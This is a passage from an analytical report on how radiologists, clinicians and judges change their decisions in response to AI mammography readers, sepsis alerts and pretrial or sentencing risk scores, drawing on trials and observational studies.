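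Counting the AI's contributions doesn't solve this problem, as PRAIM's safety net shows. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the total estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed.

But the radiologists knew about the safety net when they called those exams normal. Suppose this made them a little quicker to dismiss doubtful exams, and they would have caught 50 of the 204 cancers without the safety net. The software would still get credit for all 204. Finding the true number would require knowing how often radiologists with no safety net call the same kind of exam normal.

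The same problem arises in a large American study of Safeguard Review, a workflow in which an AI picks out suspicious exams that the first radiologist did not recall and sends them to another expert. *Study shows AI can bring specialist-level breast cancer detection to more patients*, a page by the developer, DeepHealth, reports on more than 577,000 exams and 95 radiologists. Recall among general radiologists rose from 9.06% to 10.40%. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledged that awareness of the later review may have influenced recall. They also had no data on interval cancers. A radiologist who expects a second review might read less carefully, or she might recall more women so that the reviewer doesn't find something she missed. Because the review also adds recalls, the total doesn't show which of these happened.

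Screening programs can keep the first reading independent by hiding the AI's output until both radiologists have finished. Lehnen and colleagues did this with 15,356 German women. The AI acted as a third reader and could send an exam to the consensus conference on its own. It found 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed, which raised detection by 9.5%. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* by de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), reviewers also saw the AI's opinion only after ordinary double reading had ended in no recall. They looked at 1,345 such exams and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, which raised detection by about 10%.

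These gains are smaller than the 16% to 29% in the four programmes where radiologists saw the AI's output as they worked. The Swedish trial and the German third-reader study even used versions of the software that share the same algorithm, according to its manufacturer. The difference is only a hint that seeing the output changed how radiologists read, because the margins of error overlap and the countries, women and procedures all differed.

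Radiologists may read differently even when the AI's output is hidden from them. Lehnen and colleagues point out that radiologists learned the AI's results at each consensus conference, which could have affected how they read later exams. De Vries and colleagues found that ordinary double reading at their site detected 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during the study, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study, while recall fell from 5.0% to 4.5%. They suggest that the radiologists may have performed better because they knew about the study. A looser threshold for recalling women could not explain the change, because it would have raised recall. But cancer may have been more common during the study, partly because the pandemic had delayed screening.

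### When the AI misses a cancer

Experiments with test sets can isolate radiologists' reactions to AI that don't show up in a screening programme's overall results. They address an old concern, since several studies of earlier computer-aided detection found that it could impair radiologists' performance (Imaging Technology News, 2023).

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 exams without AI and the same 60 with AI six weeks later. The researchers chose the exams so that the AI would be wrong about nearly half of them.

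On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. Readers also looked around the images slightly less with the AI, making 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second instead of 0.47.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers failed to detect lesions because they searched less. That may be part of the explanation, but a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to account for losing almost half of the cancers that readers had found before. Perhaps they noticed many of the lesions but dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

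The results for healthy women are harder to explain by automation bias. The AI had marked images from 14 healthy women in the set as suspicious. Readers recalled fewer of these women, although simply following the marks would have led them to recall more. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%.

The readers recalled fewer women both when the AI wrongly marked the images and when it wrongly left them unmarked, so they seem to have applied a stricter criterion. Low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's exam on which the AI put two marks with scores of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the 10 readers had wanted to recall her without AI, but only two did with it. The researchers counted the marks as false positives, but a reader who already found the image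 suspicious may have found a score of 35% reassuring. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar point about chest X-rays.

The AI round always came second, so readers may also have become stricter because they had seen the exams before. Hall adds that the readers had little experience with AI, and all of the marks came from one company's software.

The 32-point fall in sensitivity applies only to cancers the AI misses, so it does not mean that a programme with AI would miss a third of all its cancers. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI gave less than its highest score to 13 of 115 cancers, or 11%. If sensitivity fell by 32 points for those 11%, readers would miss between three and four more of every 100 cancers. The AI's marks on other cancers could easily make up for that, as they appear to have done in the live programmes.

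A smaller experiment, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with and without AI. On exams where the researchers had made the AI's advice conflict with the evidence, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time, but only about 17% of the time when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image its answer was based on. The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

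### When most of the exams show cancer

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists judge exams when far more of the women than usual have cancer. They used 758 old Swedish exams, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists read the exams in pairs, followed by a consensus discussion. Nobody told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer.

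| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The researchers believe that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the list and unconsciously lowered their threshold. That is probably part of the explanation. The criterion c falls from 0.93 in the original screening to −0.21 in the study without AI, but d′ also falls, from 2.4 to 1.3, which means the radiologists in the study were worse at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without. They were not the original readers, and they had no earlier images or patient histories for comparison.

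Real triage changes the mix of cancers and normal exams much less than the Swedish experiment did. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculated that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the exams would raise the rate to only about 0.8%. He wants to know whether radiologists behave as though the rise were much larger. In PRAIM, removing every exam tagged normal would have left about 14 cancers per 1,000 exams, while the Swedish test list had 500 per 1,000. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how far triage would move a radiologist's threshold, although the direction it found may well be correct.

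Adding the AI raised d′ to about 1.8 and made the radiologists stricter again. They changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and only six from normal to suspicious. About a third of the changes to normal were wrong. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match radiologists in ordinary screening, so in a list with many cancers it flagged far fewer exams than the radiologists did. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that radiologists drift towards the AI's balance of misses and false alarms. An AI that flags more readily than its users could presumably lead them to flag more exams.

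Second readers may also react to whether the first opinion came from a radiologist or an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader made the final decision. Final sensitivity was 90.7% when a radiologist read first and 85.2% when an AI did, even though the AI and the radiologists had found almost the same share of cancers as first readers (83.6% and 84.3%). The second readers may have trusted the AI less because it raised many more false alarms, or the AI may have found cancers that they would have found anyway.

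### Simulated triage and live triage

Most early evidence on triage came from simulations. A researcher runs the AI on old mammograms for which the radiologists' decisions and the women's later diagnoses are on file. She changes the decision to "normal" for every exam the AI would have cleared and keeps the radiologists' original decision for the rest. She then counts the cancers, recalls and readings that remain.

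Like the deferral models, the simulation assumes that the expert's judgments don't change. Because of this assumption, clearing exams can only remove recalls, so the simulated recall rate can't rise. Detection can't rise either, unless the researcher adds a rule that lets the AI recall women itself.

De Vries and colleagues simulated one such scheme, in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever both it and the first reader found nothing to investigate. The scheme detected every cancer that ordinary reading did, and it cut recall by 12.2% and workload by 37%. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis that includes simulations, reports similar results for triage, with detection almost unchanged and recall down by 11%.

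Live screening in Córdoba led to more recalls and found more cancers than a simulation could have predicted. A simulation of the scheme based on ordinary readings of the same women would have given a recall rate of at most 4.8% and at most 6.3 cancers detected per 1,000 screened. When radiologists saw the AI's output, the recall rate was 5.5% and they detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000. The simulation would have been wrong about the direction of both changes, overstating the savings in recalls and missing the gain in cancers found.

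In a simulation based on PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. For the other 43% of exams, they used the decisions of radiologists who had also been reading the exams tagged normal. Radiologists who saw only that 43% might judge them as they did in PRAIM, or they might recall more women, as radiologists in Córdoba did.

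Al-Bazzaz and colleagues criticise triage simulations for reusing original readings, and say that interactions between radiologists and AI "may not be possible to estimate beforehand". De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully assess changes in human behaviour in their simulated workflows.

Some studies partly account for how readers react to AI. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 22 British readers made new decisions on 8,732 exams that needed arbitration, the step at which someone settles a disagreement between the first two readings. This captures how people respond to a disagreement with an AI, but the first readings were still old ones. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated five ways of using AI in Australia and modelled automation bias.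 This is better than assuming that nobody reacts to the AI, though the modeller still has to choose how strong the bias is.

### Is a changed reading a worse one?

The results from live screening are good evidence that a performative shift need not do harm. Cancer detection rose in all four programmes, and recall also fell in Denmark. The MASAI trial was designed to change how radiologists read, and it had no more interval cancers than ordinary screening.

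AI support can also help radiologists by changing where they look. In a Dutch study described in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read 150 exams while a camera tracked their eyes. With AI support, they were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at the areas that contained lesions. Their reading time didn't change detectably, so they seem to have directed their attention better.

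Finding more cancers does not always help women, however. In PRAIM, AI support led to one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, and ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, accounted for about 0.6 of that increase. Some of these tumours would never have caused harm, so some women are treated unnecessarily. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. MASAI's results are more encouraging, as ICT&health reports that its AI group had 16% fewer invasive interval cancers and 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes.

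A good average detection rate can also hide missed cancers of a particular type. Lehnen and colleagues found three triple-negative cancers, a fast-growing kind that is hard to treat, that the AI had scored only 2, 6 and 7 out of 10. Radiologists detected all three without knowing the scores. If low scores had made them less thorough, they would have been most likely to miss these cancers. Because such misses would be rare, a screening programme would need many years of data to notice them.

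The effect of the shift may also change over time. Eisemann and colleagues describe their study as a learning phase and expect that radiologists may use the AI differently once they know it better. The company also updated its AI models three times in those 20 months. Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whom Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the X-ray machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of exams that represents its own patients.

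## Do clinicians respond less to sepsis alerts over time, and why?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early, so many hospitals use software that scans electronic health records for signs of sepsis and alerts the staff. Clinicians leave a large share of alerts from some of these systems unanswered. Studies of sepsis alerts rarely report responses month by month, so it is less certain whether clinicians answer fewer over time.

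### From a score to a treatment

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, computes a risk score from a patient's record. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, such as 6, an alert appears for a nurse or doctor.

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, interrupts clinicians less. It puts an icon in their patient list. Clinicians who click on it see the data behind the alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. They order treatment separately, so they may agree with the alert and still order antibiotics late.

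An alert helps only if the model catches the case and someone acts on it:

share of sepsis patients reached = sensitivity × share of true alerts acted on

Suppose an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases. Clinicians act on 80% of alerts at first and 40% a year later, with the same rates for true and false alerts. The share of sepsis cases in which clinicians act on an alert then falls from 48% to 24%. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would miss this decline, because the accuracy has not changed.

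Most research on sepsis alerts measures the model's accuracy but not real-world outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of emergency-department alerts, and only three looked at both.

TREWS is an exception. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS generated 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 53% of alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

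That 38% combines two rates. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts on patients whom researchers later classed as having sepsis, but only about a quarter of those on other patients. Confirmed alerts covered 55% of all patients with sepsis. If the 38% fell to 30% the next year, clinicians might be overlooking more sepsis, or they might have become better at rejecting false alarms. A hospital needs the confirmation rates for patients with and without sepsis to tell the difference.

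### Has response fallen?

The clearest decline was in responses to alerts that asked clinicians to consider patients for a clinical trial, not in responses to sepsis alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a randomised study in which response to the trial alerts fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

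Ancker and colleagues looked for a similar decline among primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received reminders about vaccines, cancer screening and other care. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccines had an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. The researchers think patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, while the remaining three had no clear pattern. Across all reminders, the median clinician accepted 18.6% in both 2010 and the first half of 2013, though the clinicians and the reminders had partly changed by then.

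This is decent evidence that people don't stop responding to an alert merely because it is familiar. It is weaker evidence on whether they learn to distrust alerts. The clinics had used the same record system since 2003, so the staff may have come to distrust its reminders long before the six new ones were added, and a response rate that starts low has little room to fall.

At Johns Hopkins, clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one within three hours. They were also less likely to dismiss an alert on a patient who had sepsis. Experience may have made them more responsive, but clinicians who liked the system from the start would also have used it more.

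Response to sepsis alerts rose sharply at Yale, but only after it changed alert systems. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports that the Epic alert fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 times a day, and that staff acknowledged 13% of alerts. With a later tool called eCART, nurses completed a sepsis screen or a similar assessment for over 90% of flagged patients. AgileMD supplies eCART, so it has an interest in the comparison. Yale also gave nurses a set procedure and tracked whether they completed it, which may have led some to fill in the forms without thinking any harder about the patient.

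Nurses can also keep answering alerts they rarely agree with. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports on two cohorts in a children's intensive care unit. Nurses completed a follow-up screen after 56% of alerts in one cohort, and 8% of those screens were positive. In the other, they completed a screen after 58% of alerts, and only 2.2% were positive. If nurses answered alerts strictly in proportion to how often the alerts were right, the completion rates should have differed more.

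How often clinicians respond also depends on what the alert asks them to do. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes an alert that offered clinicians a short lesson on sepsis care. The alert fired over 30,000 times, and the lesson got 30 views.

### Learning that most alerts are false

In 2021, researchers in Michigan published an independent test of the Epic model as it was then. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic replied that the model is meant to find patients who are harder to recognise, and that each hospital must set its own threshold.

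Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a 12% chance of sepsis after an alert, so clinicians would need to check about 8 patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15 patients for what appears to be the same policy of one alert per patient. If clinicians instead rechecked a patient every time the score exceeded 6, they would have to check 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

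Ignoring alerts can be sensible at rates like these. If 12% of alerts are true, checking them all means about 7 wasted checks for each case found, which most clinicians would probably accept for a deadly illness. At one true alert in 109, finding a case would have to be worth 108 wasted checks, which would take time from other ill patients.

People may not make this calculation. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it is correct. A clinician whose alerts are right 12% of the time would then act on about 12% of them. If she picked those alerts at random and the model caught a third of sepsis cases, she would respond to alerts for only 4% of sepsis cases. Yale's 13% is close to Michigan's 12%, but the figures come from different hospitals and the match may be a coincidence.

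In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician says that staff don't rely on their record system's alerts because the alerts aren't effective, "so there's no fatigue involved there". This is learned distrust, which rest would not remove.

### Alerts that arrive after the doctor suspects sepsis

An accurate alert is of little use if the clinician already suspects sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the Epic model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests, and because those orders are in the record, the model's prediction can reflect her suspicion.

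*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model scored 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Mirugwe describes the 87% as the share of cases in which the model identified high-risk patients. It is more likely the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

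The 2021 test supports the same conclusion. The model caught only 7% of the patients with sepsis that clinicians had missed. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% still got timely antibiotics.

A low response rate may do no harm if the alerts clinicians ignore are the late ones. In the invented example, suppose half of the patients the alert catches are already on antibiotics, so it can help only 30% of sepsis patients instead of 60%. If clinicians ignored every late alert and acted on all the others, they would respond to 50% of true alerts, and no patient would be worse off. But if they ignored half of the true alerts regardless of timing, half of the patients who needed help would not get it.

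Earlier alerts are harder for clinicians to believe. Clinicians using TREWS were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis. At one hospital, after feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. That probably made the alerts more convincing, but it also delayed them.

TREWS's developers still present early warning as its main advantage. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system for sale in May 2026. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) quotes Saria, who directs the lab that built it, as saying that no other cleared device looks for sepsis before a clinician suspects it.

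### Too many alerts

Clinicians may also trust an alert but not have time to respond to it. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused its Epic alerts when nurses said there were too many, according to EHRIntelligence. Clinicians using TREWS were slower to evaluate alerts when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours. They also dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night.

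A nurse who leaves an alert unanswered because she is busy has not changed her judgment of the patient. She would respond to alerts again as soon as the ward became quiet, so a hospital shouldn't count the unanswered alert as a performative shift.

Lowering the alert threshold makes alerts both more numerous and less accurate, so the effect of volume alone is hard to isolate. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of monitoring devices, links frequent alerts of low specificity to reduced responsiveness but does not separate the effect of frequency from that of low specificity.

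Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder they received per visit. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy caseload alone doesn't explain the effect. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year.

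The researchers used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because they could not check more than a million alerts by hand. But a clinician may ignore a repeat because she has already made up her mind about that patient. Clinicians who had rejected a reminder the first time rejected later ones 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. The finding is therefore consistent with both distrust of uninformative alerts and impatience with alerts about a decision already made.

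### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in a hospital's records:

| Explanation | Where response should be lowest | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Most alerts are false | Among clinicians whose own recent alerts were mostly false | More accurate alerts, after a delay while clinicians regain trust |
| Alerts come too late | On patients who already have tests or antibiotics ordered | Hiding alerts on those patients, with an immediate effect |
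| There are too many | In busy hours, or when several alerts arrive together | Fewer alerts, with an immediate effect even if they are no more accurate |

Another test is to compare new staff with their colleagues. If clinicians learn distrust from experience, a nurse who has never used such alerts should at first respond to more of them than her colleagues do, then gradually respond to fewer. If the problem is the volume or timing of alerts, she should respond to as few as her colleagues do from her first week.

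A hospital could directly test whether alert volume affects how often nurses respond by sending a random half of a ward's alerts to a separate team. The ward's nurses would get half as many alerts, but the share that were true would stay the same. If the nurses soon responded to a larger share of the alerts they received, the lower volume would be the likely cause.

Surveys are less useful here. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many doctors in training find existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. "Disruptive" suggests there are too many alerts, but "unhelpful" could mean the alerts are wrong or come too late.

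Two large trials have designs that could help answer this question, although both use simple clinical checklists instead of AI. The SEPTIC trial in New York, described in Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, randomised 25,668 emergency patients so that an alert went to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. It excluded patients already being treated for sepsis, so if clinicians still ignored many of its alerts, existing treatment could not be the reason.

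The SCREEN trial covered 60,000 adults on 45 Saudi hospital wards between 2019 and 2021. According to NEJM Journal Watch, each ward started using the alerts at a randomly chosen time, and staff were expected to acknowledge them. So on any given date, some wards had used the alerts for much longer than others. If staff on the wards that had used them longest acknowledged the fewest, that would be good evidence of learning or habituation. A drop in acknowledgments on every ward at once would suggest an outside cause, such as a wave of Covid-19 patients.

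Other trials show that clinicians do act on sepsis alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital in which a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In another trial, an alert combined with an automatic notice to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The notice gave the pharmacist a reason to act too, so the benefit may not have depended entirely on the doctor's response.

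Results from routine use are also encouraging. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that flagged patients were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pooled 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems. The alerts may not have caused this association, because hospitals often improve other parts of sepsis care at the same time. None of these averages can show whether staff responded less well over time.

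### When treatment makes a true alert look false

Once a hospital uses alerts, the patient records on which developers retrain the model also reflect what clinicians did in response to them.

Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would develop sepsis if nobody acted. Clinicians treat 200 of the 300 early, and in 100 of those the treatment prevents organ failure before it begins, so the records show only 200 cases of sepsis among the 1,000 patients. The alert therefore appears to have been right 20% of the time instead of 30%.

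A model trained on these records will learn that 100 patients in serious danger were safe. It will give similar patients lower scores, so clinicians will receive fewer alerts about them. Some of these patients will then develop sepsis that the old alerts would have helped prevent, and their cases may push the scores back up at the next retraining. The hospital in the earlier example switched back and forth between two policies in a similar way. The records would have been accurate if clinicians had ignored every alert, and they become more misleading as clinicians respond better.

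Clinicians learn from the same outcomes. A nurse who answers an alert, sees the patient get antibiotics and sees him stay well may conclude that the alert was false. If she judges all 100 prevented cases that way, she will also think the alert is right only 20% of the time, and she may start to ignore it. Clinicians could therefore lose trust in an effective alert partly because it helps prevent the outcomes it predicts, though no sepsis study described here measured how often this happens.

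The records can also label patients as having sepsis when they don't. The TREWS researchers identified sepsis from signs of organ dysfunction together with symptoms and orders that suggested a suspected infection, and an alert can prompt those orders. Suppose 100 of the 700 flagged patients without sepsis have organ dysfunction from another illness, and clinicians order blood cultures and antibiotics for them as a precaution. The records may then count them as sepsis patients. If the records also miss 100 of the 300 flagged patients who do have sepsis, they still show 300 sepsis patients in total. The alert's measured accuracy is then correct, even though 200 of the 1,000 flagged patients have the wrong label.

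The TREWS developers partly addressed this problem by leaving antibiotics out of the model's medication history, so prescribing them can't by itself raise a patient's score. But treatment can still change the outcome the model learns to predict. For more reliable labels, developers need patients whose clinicians received no alert, like the SEPTIC group in which neither the nurse nor the prescriber got one. Even those patients are an imperfect comparison, because the same staff also cared for patients with alerts and may have become more or less watchful with everyone.

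## How do judges and child-welfare screeners respond to risk scores?

Many American courts use risk scores to help judges decide who can go home before trial and who should go to prison. Some child-protection agencies use similar scores when someone reports that a child may be in danger. Like a sepsis alert, a risk score is advice, and a judge or call screener still decides every case. A court's score often comes with a recommended decision, so researchers can count how often judges follow the recommendation.

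### What the scores contain

These tools are much simpler than the AI systems that read mammograms. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, adds up points for nine factors based on a defendant's age and criminal record. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local officials choose a recommendation for each combination of the two scores, from release on a promise to return up to conditions such as home detention. Judges in two counties can therefore see identical scores with different recommendations.

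Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone calls its child-abuse hotline. The tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 using county records about the family, but not what the caller says. A screener who knows the allegations then decides whether to order an investigation.

Evidence from these tools applies only partly to deferral. It can show how much a label or recommendation changes an expert's decision when she has the same facts as before. Because judges and screeners get every case, whatever its score, it can't show what an expert infers from receiving a case. In the notation h(x, policy, message), these studies are mainly about the message.

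### The same risk with a new recommendation

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, so its judges were used to risk scores when a new bail law took effect in June 2011. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of an arrest and described the defendant, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer had filled in a checklist worth up to 24 points, but the judge heard only whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more).

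The new law didn't change the checklist, but it recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk estimate behind it. She studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She used high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Before the law, judges gave 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants lenient bail, meaning bail that required no money. The law raised this share by 15 percentage points.

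Some of that rise might have come from the risk level itself, which officers had to mention in the phone call after the law but could leave out before it. Albright therefore looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points. A judge could see that they were low-risk without a score, yet lenient bail rose by about as much for them as for everyone else.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cutoff. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Before the law, they were already 6.5 points more likely to get it, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and partly because fewer of these defendants had felony convictions. The recommendation therefore added at most 6.2 points, the difference between the two gaps. She estimates that judges used the risk level in only about 80% of the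 earlier cases, which could lower the effect to 4.6 points.

| Defendants | Lenient bail without the recommendation | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk | 31% | 15 |
| Misdemeanour and no points | 66% | about 15 |
| 13 points, compared with all high-risk defendants | 18% | 10 |
| At the 14-point cutoff | 16% | 4.6–6.2 |

The last two rows describe nearly the same people, but the estimates differ by a factor of about two. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so her estimate of the earlier gap at the cutoff is imprecise. Both estimates are in the same direction, and even the smaller one means that 30–40% more of these defendants got lenient bail.

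The judges' criterion for requiring money rose, although the recommendation gave them no information about defendants beyond the risk level. A developer who thought of the recommendation only as information would therefore not have predicted the change. Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face if a defendant they released commits a crime. But judges also knew from the law what the legislature wanted, and they had to give a reason for refusing the recommendation. Albright's comparison can't separate these motives.

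The risk level also affected bail decisions separately from the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the boundary between low and moderate risk were 9.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, even though both groups got the same recommendation. Judges heard the risk level over the phone but not the underlying score, so two defendants with almost the same score could seem quite different.

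Judges also follow recommendations that are wrong. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishment for each offence. When someone miscalculated the recommendation, the mistake affected the sentence. She also cites a study by Hausman (2024), in which American immigration authorities released half as many detainees after their software stopped recommending release. But the software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

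### Following the score when it suits

Kentucky's judges still followed the lenient recommendation, which was to set no money bail, for only about 46% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law moved judges roughly a fifth of the way from their old practice to full compliance. Full compliance would have required a large change, since a cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing.

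The best evidence on which advice judges reject comes from Virginia, where courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. People who scored below a cutoff were recommended for diversion, a punishment without jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

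Judges were especially reluctant to follow the score against young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After Virginia introduced the score, young offenders' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had fully complied with the score.

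Overall, judges incarcerated about as many nonviolent offenders as before, and for about as long. They gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so the totals alone don't show the score's effect. The researchers found no reliable evidence that reoffending fell. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety. Their simulations suggest that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

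When judges follow a risk score in some cases but not others, their choices can also affect racial disparities. The 2019 version found no evidence that Virginia's score widened these disparities statewide, but it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

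Researchers disagree about whether risk scores increased racial disparities in Kentucky. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also reports that a Kentucky tool increased racial disparities. But Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found no effect on disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across the state. Geography may explain some of the disagreement. If judges in mostly white counties followed the law more closely, the statewide gap would widen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

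A judge can also cite a score without relying on it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes how they selectively used scores to justify punitive decisions. If a judge decides to detain someone and then cites his high score, the score hasn't changed her judgment, but court records would show that she agreed with the tool. Rates of agreement can therefore overstate how much judges rely on scores.

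### A randomised test in Wisconsin

A randomised trial avoids that problem, because it compares decisions made with the score to decisions made without it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a written promise to return to court.

Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that the risk-score printout had little overall effect on judges' decisions. There were hints that it made judges stricter with men classed as risky and more lenient with women, which would partly cancel out in the average. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations didn't make judges' bail decisions more accurate.

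The small effect in Dane County may be consistent with the large one in Kentucky. Kentucky's recommendation came from a new state law that called for a drastic change in judges' practice, whereas Dane County's judges could ignore a printout without giving a reason.

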